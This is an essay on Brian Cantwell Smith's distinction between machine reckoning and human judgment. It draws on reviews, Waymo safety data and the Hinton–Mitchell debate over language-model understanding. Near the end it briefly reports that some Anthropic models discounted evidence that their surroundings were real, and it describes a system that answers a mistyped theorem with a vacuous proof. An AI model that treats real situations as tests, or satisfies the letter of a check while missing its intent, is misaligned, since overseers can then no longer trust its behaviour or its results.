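Smith's distinction does not limit judgment to humans. According to Schrier, he is openly sympathetic to materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. A materialist already believes that people are physical systems with judgment, and so has no obvious reason to deny judgment to every other kind of physical system. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Smith says that people will soon have to learn to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design".

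The linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024) cite Smith's distinction in *The Human and the Mechanical* but draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that a machine can never form a judgment because it is inanimate and therefore lacks *logos*, Aristotle's term for the capacity for speech and reason. This rules out machine judgment by definition, whereas Smith's conditions leave that possibility open because they concern how a system relates to the world, not what it is made of. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) pursues that possibility and proposes using Heidegger and Haugeland as guides to building models that might one day "give a damn".

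T. D. Wilson, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2019, quotes Smith as seeing nothing "on the horizon" to suggest that anyone was about to build a system capable of full judgment, or was even thinking about it. Such a system would "go to bat for the truth" and "balk at what is impossible". This is a claim about the state of research, so it could go out of date. Smith did expect "formidable reckoning prowess", so AI's successes in mathematics or programming do not contradict his view.

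The drawback is that success at a task cannot show that Smith was wrong, so he needs some other way to recognise judgment. Hauser thinks Smith provides one and shows how to determine whether a system is capable of judgment. David Chapman, who had not yet read the book, guessed in a comment on Drossbucket that its main point was that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" would mean. Chapman's guess looks closer to the truth. Smith explains what to look for, and the examples of the USB stick and the coffee cup give some idea of how to look for parts of it, but he describes no observation that would distinguish a machine that cares from one that only behaves as if it does.

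### Who should do what

Smith wrote that two things terrified him. One was that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment. The other was that reckoning would impress people so much that they would begin to expect less of each other.

A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay says the misplaced reliance is already happening. Firms use AI tools on problems that need judgment, the lawyer writes, and attorneys file references to invented cases without checking them. The example is good, but it also shows that reckoning and judgment are harder to separate than they seem. Checking whether a case exists takes a database search, which is reckoning. The attorney lacked the judgment to see that the reference needed checking and to care enough to do it.

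Smith's remedy starts with the requirement that people use a reckoning system only if they are prepared to answer for its categories, each step of its inferences and all its data. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of deep learning, because nobody can inspect millions of weak correlations one by one. It is more workable as a rule about who answers for the result. A hospital that uses a network to read X-rays would have to treat the network's mistakes as its own, including those that come from a badly chosen category. Employers already answer in roughly this way for work they did not check line by line.

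Each task should then go to whichever person or machine is capable of it. In Scientific American, Smith says that a network could record a lung tumour's density, contrast and shape as well as name the disease, and that these details might affect the choice of drug. Measuring them is reckoning, and a machine may do it better than a radiologist. But a frail patient may prefer a few good months at home to a longer course of treatment, and a doctor who helps with that decision needs to understand what it means to the patient.

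Hauser reports that Smith recommends keeping people "in the loop", so that a person can question or overrule a system's output. Smith was also interested in the reverse, where a person makes the decision with algorithms in the loop. A doctor might write a prescription herself and have software warn her that two of the drugs interact badly. The reversal matters because the doctor has to form a view before she sees the software's output, whereas a person who only approves outputs can easily end up approving all of them.

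That habit would also add to Smith's other fear, that people will come to hold human thought to the standards of reckoning. A school that marks essays by software may start to teach whatever the software rewards, and its pupils may come to think that this is good writing. The gap between people and machines could then close without any machine acquiring judgment. In 2019 Smith advised letting AI do the reckoning at which it excels while people strengthen their own commitment to judgment, ethics and the world.

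## Where reviewers and critics disagree with Smith

Most reviewers liked the book and accepted its central distinction. T. D. Wilson, reviewing it for Information Research in December 2019, found it readable but doubted that its main point would surprise anyone. The philosopher Tim Crane reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement in *Computers don't give a damn: The improbability of genuine thinking machines* (2020). In a passage from her Oxonian Review piece, reproduced in enowning's *In the Oxonian Review Maya Krishnan reviews Brian Cantwell Smith's The Promise* (2020), Maya Krishnan groups Smith with Dreyfus and Haugeland as readers who wanted Heidegger's insights without his "often daunting vocabulary". Schrier was sympathetic in Philosophy Now in 2021. Paul Taylor, writing in the London Review of Books that year, learned something from the book but wondered whether Smith was making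 "too exacting a demand" of machines.

### An ideal that people often miss

Smith makes existential commitment to the world the mark of genuine intelligence, a standard that people may also fail to meet. A political theorist who reviewed the book in 2023 objected that Smith doesn't discuss anyone who defines intelligence differently. The omission matters because people tend to revise their definitions of intelligence once a machine meets them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought that calculation was the basis of all reasoning. Once machines could calculate, people began to call calculation mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adaptability and the capacity to learn, and AI now shows all of these to some degree.

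Crane began his review with similar history. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus claimed that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which was true then but soon became false. The same year, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That was wrong too, though Crane suggests that Simon may have been mistaken only about the timing.

A commenter called "Wyrd Smythe" on the blog Drossbucket proposed a less demanding definition of judgment than Smith's. On this view, judgment comes from the vast number of associations that accompany every thought, and people who lack judgment either lack the associations or have trouble connecting them. A large neural network would be a rather good candidate for having judgment in this sense. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, might not separate judgment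 from reckoning at all. Moral choice would then be a very hard calculation, which people might do badly because they have so much at stake.

Smith has a partial answer to the utilitarian. A hospital that wants to maximise successful treatments must first decide whether a patient who survives but never leaves her bed counts as a success. Someone has to register the situation before anyone can calculate. This shows that the calculation depends on a choice of categories, but not that whoever chooses them must be existentially committed to the world.

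Smith answers the complaint about people by saying that judgment is an ideal. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him calling it "the standard to which human thinking should aspire". In the abstract of a talk for the Santa Fe Institute, Smith asks which kinds of intelligence people have and which they "may be capable of in the future", so he does not assume that they already meet this ideal. He concedes that public debate often falls short of it, but takes people's complaints about that debate as a sign that they still recognise the standard.

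The reply is convincing as an account of what judgment is. A judge who takes a bribe has failed to meet a standard of justice that doesn't apply to a coin. People mostly fall short in the broader of the two senses of "judgment" that Keer had trouble reconciling. Nearly every adult can tell an object from a description of it, but far fewer are reliably wise and just.

The ideal is much less useful for deciding who should do a particular job. Suppose a bank's loan officers are capable of judgment but are usually tired and rushed, and a network wrongly refuses half as many applicants as they do. An applicant would have good reason to prefer the network. The political theorist argues that a bank or a government has to compare how often people and machines make mistakes, and how much harm those mistakes cause, before requiring human involvement. Smith's general point about human capacities cannot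 replace that comparison.

Racism and sexism existed in people long before anyone found them in algorithms, and in his review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Elliott Hauser asks whether Smith could treat them as a kind of conceptual collapse. A loan officer who reads an applicant's surname and stops thinking has discarded the details of her case, much as a credit score does. Smith's theory can explain what is wrong with this officer, who puts a category ahead of the person in front of him and so fails to defer to the world. But having him oversee an automated system won't help the applicant, and he may be quite sure that he is only facing facts.

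Hauser also points out that algorithms now create part of the world that people are supposed to defer to. A surveyor who miscounts islands doesn't change them, but a credit score changes the life of the person it describes. Suppose a low score raises Ana's interest rate, and the higher payments cause her to miss one, which makes the score look accurate. If the lender turns her down instead, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid.

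Smith could reply that people already distinguish official facts from what lies behind them. A verdict makes a man legally guilty, but his friends may still believe he didn't do it. The distinction works when there is other evidence, such as a witness. Ana's lender has none, and could get some only by lending to some low-scoring applicants and seeing who repays. A lender that cared about being right might pay for that experiment. Deference is therefore still possible despite Hauser's objection, but institutions have to organise it, often at a cost, and a thoughtful employee can't supply it alone.

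### Does a city driver need judgment?

Smith mostly avoided Dreyfus's mistake of naming a task that computers could not do, but he came close with driving. Taylor reports in the London Review of Books that Smith thought controlling a car safely in a city would take judgment, including an awareness that one's picture of the world may be wrong. Taylor noted that a computer can play superhuman chess with no concept of what chess is, and thought it at least possible that careful engineering could similarly make a car "safe enough", "even if it doesn't really know what it is doing".

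The self-driving car crashes in the news in 2019 fit Smith's claim about what driving requires less well than they fit his fear that people would rely too much on reckoning. Wilson cited six deaths, five involving Teslas, and thought human judgment could have prevented some of them. But Tesla's system at the time required an alert person ready to take over.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

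Waymo calculated the human crash rate by dividing police-recorded crashes in the same areas by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raised the human injury figure because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

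Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Federal rules had required companies to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

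According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo volunteered. Even so, their injury figure is very close to the company's own.

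These results support Taylor. City streets are the setting Smith named, and machines that lack judgment in his sense injure people there less often than human drivers do. Much of the difference comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from its human benchmark. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A machine avoids those failings even without judgment, and steady attention may matter more than judgment for much of city driving.

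When a Waymo car meets something unusual, though, it can contact a human agent, who helps it interpret the scene. Because of this, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that "it is not autonomous driving". The crash figures therefore measure cars and support staff together. If the staff supply judgment in the few situations that call for it, the arrangement looks rather like the division of labour Smith recommended.

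Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways, which the company left out of its comparison. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

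Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But Sataua reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed them starting in late July. Its cars then kept entering construction zones.

This looks like the kind of failure Smith expected. A row of cones means that a traffic lane has become a workplace. A driver who overlooks the cones may still work this out from the diggers and the people in bright jackets, and a driver stuck behind slow patrol cars will probably guess that there is trouble ahead. But the cause could be more ordinary, such as software that recognises cones too late at freeway speed. People drive into closed lanes too, and we can't say that Waymo's cars are worse without knowing how often people do it. The suspension shows that the engineering was not yet careful enough for freeways, but not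 that better engineering would fail.

Crash rates also can't settle the disagreement over how safe is safe enough, which is about how much risk the public should accept and from whom. Waymo says that its comparison isn't meant to answer that question, which it handles through a separate review before releasing new software. Reimer thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

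Smith never gives a test for telling which tasks need judgment. The political theorist who reviewed the book suggests that political decisions do, while purely technical ones need only reckoning. Keeping a car in its lane would be technical, but deciding how much danger pedestrians should face while a company improves its product would be political. The suggestion draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks people develop judgment by engaging with fellow citizens and imagining their points of view. But Coeckelbergh also thinks almost every issue about AI is political. If he is right, the test would assign nearly everything to judgment and would be little help in dividing up the work.

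### Do language models understand?

Smith's friends disagreed about language models with much less data to go on than the crash statistics available for driving. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much to make deep learning work, told the University of Toronto that he and Smith "completely disagreed on the nature of intelligence" and had a lot of fun arguing about it. Hinton thinks that chatbots really understand what they are saying, and "in the same way as we understand it".

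Hinton's reason, explained in many lectures, is a theory about both people and machines. A language model turns each word into a long list of learned features, and the features of nearby words change one another until they fit together. In "she sat on the bank and watched the otters", "otters" strengthens the features that "bank" shares with "shore" and weakens those it shares with "loan". Hinton thinks that brains do something similar and that understanding a sentence is this process. If he is right, it is arbitrary to call the process understanding in a person and mere statistics in a machine.

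Mitchell took Smith's side at the symposium in his memory in Toronto on 9 February 2026. She said he had been right in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to address judgment, and that "it remains true today". In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the text of her talk, she counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, protein structure prediction and even fluent conversation as reckoning. She also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had asked one of AI's "godfathers" how a system without empathy or self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

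Güven Güzeldere, who held that language models fulfil Smith's critique, showed the symposium a recent New York Times headline about judgment being the one thing people have and AI lacks. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information reports that he offered it as an example of how Smith had foreseen the present debate. The headline does illustrate Smith's foresight, but it is not evidence that his critique is correct. The computer scientist Terry Winograd concluded in his endorsement of Smith's last book that generative AI is poorly suited to roles that require "genuine understanding, care, and responsibility".

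Hinton and Mitchell could agree that a chatbot answered every question correctly and still disagree, because Hinton's account concerns the process that produced the answers. Mitchell asks whether the chatbot has a self to which anything matters, and Smith would side with her.

Later in 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in many cases a program checked the proof line by line. Neither Hinton nor Mitchell was discussing these proofs in the remarks above, so any conclusion about their views is an inference. The proofs are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only rearrange what people have written, because nobody had written these arguments before. This favours Hinton's view and weakens Mitchell's doubt about whether AI can cope with new situations, at least for new problems in mathematics.

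But mathematics fits the assumptions of first-wave AI better than any other part of the world. Definitions settle what counts as a prime number and leave no doubt about whether something is one number or two. A proof checker rejects every invalid step, so a system can correct itself without caring about the truth. Smith could therefore accept all the proofs without changing his mind.

A better test is a formal statement that doesn't match what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants a theorem about even numbers but mistypes a condition, so that no number satisfies it. The statement is now true only because it applies to no numbers, and the checker will accept a one-line proof. A system that gives her this proof has satisfied the statement she typed without proving the theorem she wanted, which is the same mistake the computer made when it copied Maya's file to the wrong USB stick.

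Language models sometimes notice such slips and object that the question can't be the intended one. Unlike Maya's computer, these models evidently have some way to tell the two cases apart. This is probably the best evidence for Hinton's side, though it doesn't show whether the mistake matters to the model. Other evidence fits Smith's picture of a system that doesn't let the world correct it. In September 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though people told that an emergency is a drill can make the same mistake.
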